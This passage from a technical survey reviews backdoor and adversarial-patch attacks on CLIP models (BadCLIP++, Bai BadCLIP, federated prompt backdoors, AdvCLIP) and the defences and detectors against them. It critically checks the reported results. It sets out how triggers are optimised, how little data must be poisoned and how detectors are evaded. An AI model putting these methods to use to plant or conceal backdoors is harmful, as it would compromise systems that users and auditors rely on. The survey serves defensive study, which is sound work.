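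Hossain and colleagues did not test their defence against Liang BadCLIP. The detection step would probably work, since the segmentation model should find no banana in a patched photo of a dog, however well the attacker optimised the patch. The removal step is less likely to work, because Liang and colleagues designed their patch to survive this kind of fine-tuning.

### Scanning the weights alone

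*Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AMDET, a detector that needs no knowledge of a model's training data, trigger or target. AMDET examines only the text encoder, so it can find a trigger phrase but not a patch. It needs the model's weights, 4,000 ordinary texts and an earlier model of the same family that the defender assumes is clean.

In a backdoored text encoder, a trigger word draws most of the network's attention and makes the internal representations of all the words in the sentence nearly alike. The detector AMDET searches for an artificial word embedding that has this effect on many texts, changes their meaning and behaves differently in the clean model. Across 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean models, its F1 score, which combines missed backdoors and false alarms, was 89.90%. A scan took just over five and a half minutes on average.

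Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI's official CLIP also contains such embeddings, although nobody planted them. AMDET distinguishes these "natural" backdoors from planted ones by checking how smooth the loss is around them, since it is smoother around planted ones. A search can therefore find backdoor-like behaviour in a clean model, which matters for image detectors too.

A defender who has only the weights is in a weaker position against image triggers. In *BadCLIP++*'s tests, the detectors MM-BD and SEER flagged 60% and 40%, respectively, of models backdoored with Liang BadCLIP, and each flagged 10% of clean models. All the detection rates in that comparison are multiples of 10%, so each may be based on as few as ten models.

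### Cleaning each image through queries

When CLIP runs behind an online service, the defender cannot change it and has to clean the images instead. The September 2026 paper *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* introduces CLIPGuard, which does this. It needs only embeddings and similarity scores from the service, and uses outside models to segment and repair each image.

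CLIPGuard divides the image into a grid, covers one cell at a time and measures how far the embedding moves. A small trigger that controls the output produces a large shift when something covers it. Within the most sensitive cells, a segmentation model outlines candidate regions, and an inpainting method fills each region with plausible background. CLIPGuard then gives region $s$ the score

$$\alpha\,\Delta e_s+\beta\,\Delta\mathrm{Sim}_s,$$

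where $\Delta e_s$ is the distance the embedding moves after the repair and $\Delta\mathrm{Sim}_s$ is the average drop in similarity to the texts that CLIP had ranked highest. If the score exceeds a threshold, the repair stays.

On STL10, this cut Liang BadCLIP's ASR from 98.23% to 3.34% but also lowered accuracy from 88.60% to 81.67%. With an 8×8 grid, processing took 0.16 seconds per image on STL10 and about a second on larger images. The attacker in these tests poisoned 10% of the training images, far more than Liang and colleagues' 0.3%, so the results may not carry over to a weaker backdoor.

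On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the reported ASR fell from 98.80% to 2.13%, but these figures look unreliable. The accuracy before the defence, 58.60%, is surprisingly low for ten easily distinguished classes, and it is the same as the accuracy Liang and colleagues reported on all 1,000 classes with a different encoder. The ASRs for two other defences are also identical on STL10 and ImageNet, to two decimal places.

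### BadCLIP++, the attackers' reply

In February 2026, Liang and several co-authors published BadCLIP++, which they designed to be harder to notice and remove. Liang BadCLIP replaced the whole caption of a poisoned image, so a filter could look for captions that did not match their images. BadCLIP++ inserts a phrase about the target into the original caption, which still describes the photo. Its trigger resembles a small QR code, which people expect to see on posters and packaging.

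Mixed captions weaken the attack because much of each caption still describes the original photo. Adding them to Liang BadCLIP lowered the ASR from 98.81% to 63.22%. To compensate, Liang BadCLIP chooses pairs whose mixed captions lie, on average, close to the target in the text encoder's embedding space. It also optimises the trigger so that patched images cluster tightly near the average embedding of real photos of the target.

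If the attacker controls the training, BadCLIP++ adds two more loss terms. One brings the patched images closer to their mixed captions. The other discourages changes to the weights that matter most for clean data. These terms are responsible for much of its persistence:

| Version | ASR, no defence | ASR after CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Liang BadCLIP | 98.81% | 89.60% |
| Liang BadCLIP with mixed captions | 63.22% | 23.95% |
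| BadCLIP++ without the training terms | 98.92% | 81.13% |
| BadCLIP++ with the caption-matching term | 99.99% | 99.98% |
| Full BadCLIP++ | 99.99% | 99.98% |

An attacker who can only poison the data cannot use BadCLIP++'s training terms. Without them, BadCLIP++ survives CleanCLIP less well than its predecessor, so its main benefit to such an attacker is concealment.

The full attack poisons 0.3% of the pairs. The abstract of *BadCLIP++* puts its ASR above 99.90% under nineteen defences, but the paper's own results do not support this. Only eight of the nineteen produce a cleaned or safely trained model whose ASR is reported:

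| Defence | Liang BadCLIP | BadCLIP++ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.50% | 99.99% |
| CleanCLIP | 89.60% | 99.98% |
| TSC | 96.57% | 99.99% |
| ABL | 99.68% | 99.91% |
| UBT | 0.02% | 98.67% |
| RoCLIP | 90.13% | 97.05% |
| CleanerCLIP | 1.61% | 96.32% |
| SafeCLIP | 0.12% | 0.37% |

The results change most for UBT, which makes a model unlearn suspicious pairs, and CleanerCLIP, both of which had nearly eliminated Liang BadCLIP. SafeCLIP stopped BadCLIP++, but the resulting model was only 15.21% accurate. The paper attributes this low accuracy to the defence. However, SafeCLIP reached only 20.94% on unpoisoned data, close to what CLIP models trained from scratch on CC3M usually reach, so the low accuracy may be mostly due to a small training set.

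The other eleven defences detect suspicious models, inputs or training pairs. DECREE flagged 10% of the BadCLIP++ models, MM-BD 30% and SEER 20%. Five methods that check inputs during use did little better than guessing. The best data filter, Huang and colleagues' outlier detector, found 68.38% of the poisoned pairs. That would still leave about 470 of the 1,500 in the training data, and Bansal and colleagues had planted a backdoor with a plain patch using only 75.

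In the tests on real objects, BadCLIP++ succeeded 65.03% of the time, while Liang BadCLIP failed completely. Liang et al. attribute this to the black-and-white pattern, which survives printing and blurring better than a coloured patch.

### Does the proof explain the persistence?

The earlier theorem about Liang BadCLIP assumed that the gradients of the clean loss and the backdoor loss do not oppose each other. *BadCLIP++* offers a proof of this for the new attack. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest allowed distance between the average embedding of patched images and that of real target photos, and let $m$ be the distance from the target photos to the average of other photos. The number $\kappa\ge1$ measures how unevenly changes to the weights affect the embeddings. If $m>\kappa\varepsilon$, the new theorem says that the clean gradient $g_{\text{clean}}$ and the backdoor gradient $g_{\text{bd}}$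 satisfy

$$g_{\text{clean}}\cdot g_{\text{bd}}\ \ge\ 0.$$

This puts the idea behind Liang BadCLIP's image term into mathematical form. A second result limits how much one clean step of size $\eta$ can raise the backdoor loss:

$$\Delta L_{\text{bd}}\ \le\ -\eta\,g_{\text{bd}}\cdot g_{\text{clean}}+\tfrac12 C\eta^2\|g_{\text{clean}}\|^2,$$

where $C$ limits the curvature of the loss. Liang and his co-authors conclude that the backdoor survives if $\eta$ is small enough.

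The theorem alone does not establish that conclusion. If the gradients are orthogonal, the first term is zero and the second is positive for every step size, so the bound allows some forgetting. The bound rules out forgetting only if $g_{\text{bd}}\cdot g_{\text{clean}}$ is strictly positive and the step size $\eta$ is at most $2\,g_{\text{bd}}\cdot g_{\text{clean}}/(C\|g_{\text{clean}}\|^2)$. Like the earlier theorem, the bound covers only one step, and it concerns the loss, not the ASR.

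The proof also assumes that the defender's updates keep the model in a region where patched images match their captions closely. According to the paper, the two training terms enforce this in practice. But the attacker uses those terms while planting the backdoor, and a defender who fine-tunes the model later has no reason to include them. A larger learning rate or a different loss could move the model out of that region.

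The argument that patched images gather in a tight cluster has a similar gap. In the proof, each embedding moves separately towards the average, but in the real attack all the images share one patch, and there may be no patch that brings all their embeddings together. The measured resistance to CleanCLIP is therefore better evidence than the theorem that the backdoor persists, at least for the training settings tested.

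### Which defences have faced BadCLIP++

Besides the eight defences in the table, the tests covered three model detectors (DECREE, MM-BD and SEER), five input checks (STRIP, SCALE-UP, TeCo, BDetCLIP and DeDe) and three data filters (Huang and colleagues' detector, VDC and PSBD). They did not include RVPT, InverTune, EftCLIP, AMDET or CLIPGuard, and the papers on those five defences do not test BadCLIP++ either. RVPT, EftCLIP and AMDET came out before BadCLIP++. CLIPGuard came out seven months after it, but the CLIPGuard paper tests only the original Liang BadCLIP.

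InverTune and CLIPGuard are the most likely to work against BadCLIP++, because they exploit properties that it keeps. Its trigger is still a small patch that determines the output, so covering the patch should move the embedding. The backdoor also still makes it easy for an adversarial perturbation to move an image into the target class. RVPT's performance is harder to predict, because BadCLIP++ places patched images even closer to real photos of the target, whose features RVPT has to preserve.

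## Bai BadCLIP, a backdoor planted during prompt learning

Bai BadCLIP, which Bai and colleagues published in 2023, puts a backdoor in the small network that adjusts a learned prompt to each image. It leaves both of CLIP's encoders unchanged and needs only 16 labelled images per class. On average across eleven datasets, it made CLIP classify more than 99% of triggered images as the target class, even when the images showed classes missing from the attacker's training data.

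### From learned prompts to prompts computed from the image

On Caltech101, a set of photos of objects, adding the word "a" before the class name raised CLIP's accuracy by more than five points. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, developed CoOp so that people would not have to find such wordings by trial and error. CLIP converts each piece of a text into a vector of 512 numbers before the text encoder processes it. CoOp keeps the vector $c_i$ for the name of class $i$ and replaces the words around it with $M$ vectors that training can set freely:

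$$t_i=[v_1,\ v_2,\ \dots,\ v_M,\ c_i].$$

Training adjusts the context vectors to make the correct class of each labelled image more likely. With 16 images per class, CoOp beat hand-written prompts by about 15 points on average across eleven datasets, and by more than 45 points on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images.

The learned vectors need not correspond to any words, and Zhou, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to see what they represent. This matters for security because nobody can tell whether a list of 512-number vectors is harmless by reading it, as they could with "a photo of a dog".

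CoOp's other weakness, its poor accuracy on new classes, is plain on DTD, a set of textures, where it reached only 41.18%, compared with 59.90% for hand-written prompts. In a follow-up paper, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, argued that a fixed context becomes too closely fitted to the training classes. In their new method, CoCoOp, a small network $h_\theta$ takes the image embedding $f(x)$ and produces one vector, which CoCoOp adds to every context vector:

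$$v_m(x)=v_m+h_\theta(f(x)).$$

The network has two layers and a hidden width one sixteenth that of the input. With 512-dimensional embeddings and four context vectors, there are about 35,000 trained parameters, a tiny fraction of CLIP's size.

With CoCoOp, the class texts change with each image, so the system must embed them again each time, which slows training. Changing the image can also alter the text embeddings, and Bai BadCLIP depends on this.

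### What the attacker controls

The attacker is a malicious prompt-learning service that gives a customer the context vectors and the small network to use with a genuine copy of CLIP. Bai and colleagues assume the service knows CLIP's weights and structure, which are public for OpenAI's models.

The attacker may not have images from the customer's exact task, so Bai and colleagues also tested training on other classes from the same dataset, on a different dataset, and on a different style of image. They wanted the backdoored prompts to classify clean images better than hand-written prompts do, since otherwise the customer would have no reason to use them.

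Customers can avoid this attack by training the prompts themselves, which takes few images and little computing power compared with retraining CLIP. But Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) argue in *CLIP-Inspector* that many organisations lack the data, computing power or expertise to do this, and so outsource it.

The attacker also has to get an image with the trigger into the customer's system later. This is easiest when the attacker can submit image files directly, because the trigger is faint noise over the whole image and would be hard to preserve through printing or re-photographing. Bai and colleagues add the noise to digital images and report no tests of either.

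### Training the noise and the network together

Let $\delta$ be the noise, $t$ the target class and $\tilde p(y\mid x)$ the probability of class $y$ when the network $h_\theta$ supplies the context for image $x$. Training uses two losses:

$$L_{\text{tri}}(\theta,\delta)=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\tilde p(t\mid x+\delta)\big],\qquad L_{\text{cle}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\tilde p(y\mid x)\big].$$

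In the second loss, $y$ is the correct class of the clean image. The attacker minimises the sum of the two losses under the limit $\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$, which caps the change to every pixel value. Bai and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 4 on a scale from 0 to 255, a change too small for a person to notice.

The trigger loss $L_{\text{tri}}$ falls when the model classifies images with the noise as the target class, and it trains both the noise and the network. The clean loss $L_{\text{cle}}$ is the ordinary prompt-learning loss. It trains only the network, because clean images contain no noise.

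Suppose the target is "banana" and someone adds the noise to a photo of a dog. The noise shifts the image embedding slightly, which changes the context the network produces. The same context goes into the prompts for "dog", "banana" and every other class, but it can affect each class differently because the text encoder processes it together with the class name. Training finds a context that makes the "banana" text the best match for triggered images.

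Bai and colleagues separated the two effects by giving the image encoder and the prompt network different versions of the same photo. The similarity to the target text was highest on average when both received the noise. Jindal and colleagues later plotted the outputs of a backdoored model and found that the embeddings of clean and triggered images largely overlapped, but the prompt network's outputs for triggered images formed tight clusters. The prompt network therefore turns a small change in the image embedding into a large change in the text.

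Bai and colleagues found that training the noise and the network together from the start gave worse results, perhaps because the two losses conflict. They first train the noise alone for three passes through the data, with the network fixed at random initial values, which gives the joint training a better starting point. Then they train both for ten passes.

Warm-up had a small measured benefit, mostly on clean images. It raised clean accuracy from 78.10% to 79.55% on the classes used in training and from 67.80% to 69.86% on new ones. The attack would work without warm-up, which raised the ASR on new classes only from 98.43% to 99.02% and slightly lowered it on the training classes, from 99.64% to 99.52%.

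### Results on eleven datasets

Bai and colleagues split the classes of each dataset into two equal groups and trained only on the first, called the seen classes. Most experiments used a Vision Transformer version of CLIP, ViT-B/16. The table gives averages over the eleven datasets.

| Prompts | Clean accuracy, seen | Clean accuracy, unseen | ASR, seen | ASR, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 69.34% | 74.22% | – | – |
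| CoOp | 82.69% | 63.22% | – | – |
| CoCoOp | 80.47% | 71.69% | – | – |
| Bai BadCLIP | 79.55% | 69.86% | 99.52% | 99.02% |

The backdoor lowers average accuracy by 0.9 points on seen classes and 1.8 on unseen ones, compared with CoCoOp without the backdoor. A customer who looked only at the averages would probably not suspect anything. But on unseen breeds in OxfordPets, a set of cat and dog photos, accuracy was 84.03%, compared with 97.69% for CoCoOp and 97.26% for hand-written prompts. A customer could notice this 13-point loss by comparing the purchased prompts with "a photo of a" followed by the breed name.

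That loss may not be typical. Jindal and colleagues repeated the attack on ten of the datasets and got 92.74% accuracy on the unseen pet classes, four points below their clean model. Their ASR averaged 99.04% on seen classes and 96.70% on unseen ones, so they reproduced the main result.

The attack needs very little data or noise. With one labelled image per class, the ASR on three datasets was between 88% and 98%, and with four it was above 98% on all three. Lowering the noise limit from 4 to 1 made almost no difference. On STL10, with 16 labelled images per class and a ResNet-50 encoder, the attack reached an ASR of 98.57% without the thousands of extra images that BadEncoder needs.

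Bai and colleagues also trained the prompts and the noise on ImageNet and tested them on the ten other datasets. The average ASR was 99.98%, and clean accuracy was 65.31%, close to CoCoOp's 65.74%. On four variants of ImageNet, including one made of sketches, the ASR averaged 99.92%.

These transfer results show a limited threat because the target class stays the same. Bai and colleagues use the first class of the training set as the target and keep it when they test on other data. An attacker who trained on ImageNet could make a customer's food classifier label a food photo as the target ImageNet class, but only if that class were among the classifier's labels. The unseen-class tests have the same limitation. Jindal and colleagues, whose version follows Bai's, add the target to the list of unseen classes. The backdoor works on images of new classes, but there is no evidence that the attacker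 can pick a new target after training.

The attack also works in retrieval. Bai and colleagues trained the prompts on 3% of the training data from Flickr30K, a set of captioned photos. The attacker's target then ranked first for 98.3% of triggered images. For clean images, the correct result ranked first 85.2% of the time, compared with 85.9% for CoCoOp and 83.0% for hand-written prompts. In classification, two versions of OpenCLIP were just as vulnerable, with ASRs of 98.81% and 99.90% on UCF101, a human action dataset.

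### Why the context has to depend on the image

Bai and colleagues tested what the small network contributes by running the same attack with fixed context vectors, as in CoOp, so that the noise could change only the image embedding.

| Context | ASR, seen | ASR, unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed for all images | 95.31% | 2.21% |
| Computed from each image | 99.52% | 99.02% |

With a fixed context, the backdoor works on the training classes and almost disappears on new ones. Let $V$ be the fixed context, $s$ the similarity between an image and a text, and $[V,c_j]$ the prompt for class $j$. A triggered image goes to the target only if

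$$s(x+\delta,[V,c_t])>s(x+\delta,[V,c_j])\quad\text{for every other class }j.$$

Training enforces this for the seen classes but does not suppress the scores of class names the customer adds later. The faint noise also leaves much of the photo's content in the embedding, so a triggered photo of a new class can still match its correct name best.

A fixed context must also classify clean images correctly, so it cannot always favour the target. The small network avoids this conflict by producing different contexts for clean and triggered images. The context for triggered images only has to make the target score highest, and it apparently does so against almost any other class name. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the change in the text embeddings, but they did not test whether that change mainly raises the target's score or lowers the others.

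The learned noise seems to matter less than the network. Jindal and colleagues trained CoCoOp networks with three older triggers, using 10% poisoned images. A fixed pattern blended into the image had an ASR of 97.65% on unseen classes, slightly higher than the 96.70% for Bai's noise in the same tests. The pattern was visible, and its pixel changes were at least ten times as large as the noise's. Learning the noise therefore mainly makes the trigger invisible. A faint trigger that changed only about 3% of the pixels had an ASR of only 52.18% on unseen classes.

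Fixed prompts are still unsafe for a customer whose list of classes never changes, because the ASR on seen classes was above 95%. They would only keep the backdoor from spreading to new classes, and they lose the accuracy on those classes that CoCoOp was designed to recover.

### Defences that look in the wrong place

Most of the defences that Bai and colleagues tested were poorly suited to their attack. Neural Cleanse looks for a small patch, but Bai BadCLIP's trigger changes every pixel of the image slightly, so there may be no patch to find. On Caltech101, Neural Cleanse gave the backdoored model scores as unremarkable as the clean model's.

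The noise is hard to find for any detector that favours triggers with few altered pixels. Jindal and colleagues explain that such a search pushes a handful of pixels to extreme values instead of changing all of them a little. Detectors that inspect the encoder, such as DECREE, could examine the right kind of change, but the encoder here is the official one and contains no backdoor.

Bai and colleagues also tested three kinds of further training on Caltech101. FT-SAM fine-tunes a model toward weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

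| Defence | Clean accuracy, seen | ASR, seen | ASR, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8% | 99.7% | 99.2% |
| CleanCLIP | 97.7% | 89.2% | 86.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 97.5% | 98.9% | 99.2% |
| FT-SAM | 96.1% | 99.1% | 97.8% |

CleanCLIP helped most, but it was designed to break a link between images and captions inside CLIP's encoders, and this backdoor is outside those encoders. Ordinary fine-tuning probably fails because, as with the earlier backdoors, the clean images never contain the trigger.

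Pruning the channels most sensitive to changes in the input removed the backdoor only at settings that also ruined clean accuracy. TeCo, which looks for inputs whose predictions react inconsistently to image corruptions, scored 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing. These tests all used one dataset, and none of the defences targeted the prompt network specifically.

### CLIP-Inspector: searching for faint noise

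CLIP-Inspector, from April 2026, is a detector designed for this attack. It is meant for an independent auditor who has the delivered model, about 1,000 unlabelled images of other things and a list of possible target classes, but no examples of the trigger.

For each candidate class $c$, the auditor looks for noise that makes the model choose $c$ on all the images. With $s_k$ as the similarity score for class $k$, including the context that the network computes, the search minimises

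$$-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[s_c(x+\delta)-\max_{k\ne c}s_k(x+\delta)\Big]\quad\text{such that}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\frac{4}{255}.$$

The expression in brackets is the candidate class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. The search runs for only 32 steps per class. Noise this weak rarely controls a clean model's output after so little training, but a backdoored model already contains a shortcut to the target class. On Caltech101, noise computed for the target class worked on 94.74% of images in a model with Bai's backdoor and on 7.51% in a clean model.

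The detector then scores each class by how often its noise works and how low its loss is, both relative to the other classes. It standardises the scores and reports a backdoor if one class's score is at least two standard deviations above the average.

Jindal and colleagues tested 10 clean models and 40 backdoored ones, made by planting Bai BadCLIP and the three adapted triggers on each of ten datasets. The detector classified 47 of the 50 correctly. It missed two backdoors, one of them Bai's on EuroSAT, and wrongly flagged one clean model. Its scores separated clean from backdoored models with a rating of 0.973, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Neural Cleanse reached 0.495, and Pixel Backdoor, a similar method that counts altered pixels, reached 0.687. The detector also found all ten backdoors with the visible blended pattern, although its noise was far weaker than that trigger.

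An auditor with labelled images can use the reconstructed noise for repair. Jindal and colleagues added the noise to clean images, kept the correct labels and trained the prompts a little further. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't include such images, which activate the backdoor but carry the correct label. The repair cut the average ASR of Bai BadCLIP from 98.48% to 7.61%, while accuracy fell from 81.76% to 81.35%.

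They also designed an attack to evade the detector. It trains the model to react to the exact noise but to classify images with slightly altered noise correctly, which makes the trigger harder to reconstruct. This lowered the attack's ASR to 64.07% on seen classes and 48.02% on unseen ones. Jindal and colleagues count eight of ten such models as detected. They exclude the one for UCF101 because its reconstructed noise worked less than half the time. The same was true for DTD, so applying the rule to both would leave seven detected.

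The method needs a candidate list that contains the real target. The lists in the tests always did, and had up to 50 classes per model. Scanning 50 classes took just under an hour on one data-centre GPU, so scanning all 1,000 ImageNet classes could take most of a day.

The detector also has trouble with classifiers that have few classes, because none of $n$ values can lie more than $\sqrt{n-1}$ standard deviations above their average. With four classes the limit is about 1.7, so the detector could never flag such a model at its default threshold of 2. EuroSAT has only ten classes, for which the limit is 3. Jindal and colleagues attribute the missed EuroSAT backdoor to classes that are hard to tell apart, but the small number of classes may have contributed.

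### When many participants train one prompt

In 2025, two groups extended the attack to federated prompt learning, in which many participants, called clients, each train a prompt on their own private images. They send only the prompt to a central server, which averages the prompts and returns the result. A malicious client can thus contribute to a prompt that everyone uses. Even customers who avoid outside services are exposed if they take part in such a project.

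*SABRE-FL* (Khan, Chandio and Anwar, June 2025) adapted Bai BadCLIP to this setting. Malicious clients, a quarter of the total, added learned noise to some of their images and labelled those images as the target class. The ASR was 93.9% on FGVC Aircraft, but between 16.3% and 41.7% on four other datasets. Honest clients dilute the backdoor when the server averages the prompts. Each malicious client also learned its own noise, so their contributions may not have fully reinforced one another. When at least half the clients were malicious, the ASR exceeded 80% on most datasets.

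*BadPromptFL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reported stronger results two months later. In this attack, the malicious clients secretly average their noise after each round so that they all train the same trigger. On eight datasets with ViT-B/16, the ASR ranged from 63.26% to 97.49% and averaged about 83%, while clean accuracy fell by at most 1.1 points. In most tests, the ASR approached 100% once more than 20% of the clients were malicious.

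The shared trigger is a plausible reason for the difference, though Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also allowed noise twice as strong as Bai's. Their clients train a fixed context, with no network to adapt it to each image. This is consistent with Bai's comparison, because a fixed context can carry a backdoor for classes seen in training, and the clients collectively trained on the test classes. Both papers claim the first backdoor attack on federated prompt learning, but *SABRE-FL* came out first.

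### Filtering out malicious clients

Khan and colleagues also propose a defence. They train a detector on Caltech101 to distinguish embeddings of clean images from embeddings of images with learned noise. During federated training, clients send embeddings of their images to the server, which excludes the clients whose embeddings are most suspicious. The table compares the ASR under this defence with the ASR under FLAME, an existing defence for federated learning.

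| Dataset | No defence | FLAME | SABRE-FL |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGVC Aircraft | 93.9% | 16.4% | 7.6% |
| Flowers | 41.7% | 3.8% | 1.1% |
| DTD | 34.8% | 8.7% | 6.8% |
| Food101 | 20.6% | 3.2% | 1.9% |
| Pets | 16.3% | 7.8% | 4.4% |

Accuracy on clean images stayed within about 1.3 points of the undefended model's. The detector worked on all five datasets even though its training images came from a sixth.

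This success seems to conflict with Jindal and colleagues' plot, in which the embeddings of clean and triggered images largely overlap. Khan and colleagues' own plot shows a clear gap. The models and triggers differ, and a two-dimensional plot can hide differences that exist in 512 dimensions. In Bai BadCLIP, the prompt network receives only the image embedding. If it reacts differently to triggered images, the embedding must contain a difference that a small network can detect, so a detector trained on embeddings is feasible in principle.

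The filter depends on two assumptions that an attacker could exploit. The server needs a rough estimate of how many clients are malicious, because it removes a set number in every round. Some attackers remain if the estimate is too low, and the server removes honest clients if it is too high. The server also relies on clients to send embeddings of the images they trained on. A malicious client could train on triggered images and send the embeddings of clean ones.

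Defences that compare only the submitted prompts gave mixed results against *BadPromptFL*. With ViT-B/16, Multi Metric, which looks for unusual updates, cut the ASR to 2.07% on DTD but left it at 87.82% on Oxford Flowers. FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble one another, cut it to 4.38% on Oxford Flowers, but accuracy there fell from 94.76% to 57.25%, below the 71.30% of a model with no prompt learning. Neural Cleanse again found nothing, and pruning again removed the model's accuracy along with the backdoor. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues did not test SABRE-FL's filter, so it is unclear whether it would stop malicious clients that share one trigger.

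## AdvCLIP, a universal adversarial patch

The backdoors described so far all require the attacker to tamper with training data, weights or prompts. AdvCLIP, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2023, is not a backdoor, because it leaves the victim's model unchanged. The attacker needs only a copy of the public encoder that the victim uses, and computes one small patch from it. When the patch appears on an image, it disrupts retrieval and classification in systems built on the encoder.

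The attacker knows nothing about the victim's task, so any error counts as a success. Zhou and colleagues assume that the victim keeps CLIP's weights fixed and trains at most a linear layer on its embeddings. They argue that a victim who retrained CLIP itself would lose the benefits of using it.

### How the attacker trains the patch

A neural network called the generator takes a fixed set of random numbers $z$ and outputs a patch $G(z)$. The attacker pastes this patch onto each image $x_i$ in a set of captioned images, which need not resemble the victim's data:

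$$\tilde x_i=x_i\odot(1-m)+G(z)\odot m,$$

where the mask $m$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. CLIP embeds the patched images, and training adjusts the generator to lower a sum of four losses:

$$10\,L_{\text{dist}}+5\,L_{\text{nbr}}+L_{\text{size}}+L_{\text{real}}.$$

The distance loss $L_{\text{dist}}$ pushes each patched image away from its clean original and from its caption. Its image part is

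$$\log\frac{e^{\cos(f(\tilde x_i),f(x_i))/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(f(\tilde x_i),f(x_j))/\tau}},$$

averaged over the batch. The fraction is the probability of matching the patched photo to its own original among all the clean photos in the batch. CLIP's training raises this kind of probability for matching pairs, and AdvCLIP lowers it. The text part is the same formula with captions in place of clean photos.

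The neighbour loss $L_{\text{nbr}}$ changes which images lie near one another. The other two losses make the patch less conspicuous. $L_{\text{size}}$ penalises large changes to the image, and $L_{\text{real}}$ rewards patches that a second network, the discriminator, cannot distinguish from ordinary image content.

Zhou and colleagues use a generator because they want a patch that moves images far from their original class. A patch that barely crosses the boundary between two classes might fail once the victim trains a new layer and the boundary shifts. But the generator always receives the same input, so once trained it produces a single fixed patch, and an attacker could instead optimise the pixels directly, as Liang and colleagues did. Zhou and colleagues did not test the same losses without a generator, so how much the generator helps is unknown.

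### The neighbour graph, and why distance alone was not enough

Zhou and colleagues give an example of how a distance-based attack can fail. A patch may move a dog photo far enough in the embedding space for an image classifier to label it a cat, but a search system may still match the photo with text about dogs, because images and texts occupy the space differently.

There is also a geometric reason. Suppose the patch moved every image embedding by the same vector $s$. Each embedding would be far from its original, but the embeddings would keep their relative positions. For a text query with embedding $v$, the score of image $i$ would change from $u_i\cdot v$ to $u_i\cdot v+s\cdot v$, ignoring the rescaling to length 1. If every image in the collection carried the patch, all the scores would change by the same amount and the search results would stay in the same order.

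The neighbour loss counters this by changing the images' relative positions. Let $d_{ij}$ be the cosine distance between the embeddings of images $i$ and $j$, which is one minus their cosine similarity, and let $\rho_j$ be the distance from image $j$ to its nearest neighbour. The graph gives each pair the weight

$$p_{i|j}=\frac{2-(d_{ij}-\rho_j)}{\sum_{k\ne j}\big(2-(d_{jk}-\rho_j)\big)},$$

which Zhou and colleagues interpret as the probability that image $i$ is a neighbour of image $j$. Subtracting $\rho_j$ gives the nearest neighbour a value of 2 above the fraction line, whether image $j$ lies in a crowded region or a sparse one. This keeps tight clusters from breaking away as separate graphs.

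In an invented example, a dog photo is at distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 from another dog, a wolf and a boat. The numerators are 2, 1.7 and 1.3, which give probabilities of 40%, 34% and 26%. If the patch changes the distances to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, the probabilities become 31%, 33% and 36%, and the boat becomes the most likely neighbour.

AdvCLIP uses cross-entropy to compare the graph of the patched images with the graph of the clean images and with the graph of the captions. Cross-entropy is high when pairs that are likely neighbours in one graph have low probability in the other. Training the generator raises both cross-entropies.

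Zhou and colleagues tested the two losses separately and together in retrieval with a ResNet-50 encoder. The distance loss alone produced a weak attack, and using both worked best.

### Results on five encoders

The tests used five versions of OpenAI's CLIP and eight datasets. Four of these, NUS-WIDE, Pascal-Sentence, Wikipedia and XmediaNet, pair images with text and were used for both retrieval and classification. The other four, CIFAR10, STL10, GTSRB and ImageNet, were used only for classification. The patch sat in the bottom right corner of the image and could cover 3% of it. On a 224×224 image, that is a square of about 39×39 pixels, six times the area of Liang BadCLIP's patch.

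The retrieval score is mean average precision, which is high when relevant results come near the top. The next table gives the drop in points, first for searches from an image and then for searches from text. Adv-Patch is an older universal patch designed for ordinary image classifiers. Zhou and colleagues trained their own patch on NUS-WIDE.

| Encoder and dataset | Adv-Patch (image / text queries) | AdvCLIP (image / text queries) |
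|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Pascal | 30.0 / 20.5 | 67.0 / 58.5 |
| ResNet-50, Wikipedia | 9.1 / 10.6 | 45.2 / 43.7 |
| ViT-B/16, Pascal | 15.0 / 16.0 | 66.0 / 65.5 |
| ViT-B/16, Wikipedia | 27.1 / 19.7 | 54.8 / 62.3 |

Attacks that spread faint noise over the whole image were less effective, causing a drop of at most 20 points. They are less suitable for comparison because a visible patch can change the pixels it covers much more than faint noise can. One of them, Co-Attack, normally computes separate noise for each image, but Zhou and colleagues applied the noise from one randomly chosen image to all the others.

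AdvCLIP's strength varied widely between encoders. The following averages are for the patches trained on NUS-WIDE, with a separate patch for each encoder.

| Encoder | Average drop in retrieval score | Average drop in accuracy | Range of accuracy drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 47.7 | 63.0 | 45.9 to 78.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 30.5 | 40.4 | 11.6 to 62.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 64.6 | 80.3 | 59.7 to 95.6 |
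| ViT-B/32 | 38.8 | 65.2 | 41.3 to 79.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | 27.0 | 51.0 | 34.4 to 74.5 |

The smallest and largest drops in accuracy were both on STL10, at 11.6 points for ResNet-101 and 95.6 points for ViT-B/16. Zhou and colleagues conclude that Vision Transformers are more vulnerable than ResNets, but these averages support that only for ViT-B/16. In retrieval, ViT-L/14 was the hardest of the five to attack, and ResNet-50 was easier to attack than ViT-B/32.

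The patch's effect also depends heavily on the attacker's training images. Training on XmediaNet instead of NUS-WIDE reduced the drop on STL10 from 95.6 to 20.9 points for ViT-B/16, but increased it from 11.6 to 36.0 points for ResNet-101. One weak result is therefore poor evidence that an encoder is robust. The attacker also does not need the victim's data. On Wikipedia with ResNet-50, a patch trained on NUS-WIDE lowered retrieval scores by 44.5 points on average, compared with 23.1 for one trained on Wikipedia itself.

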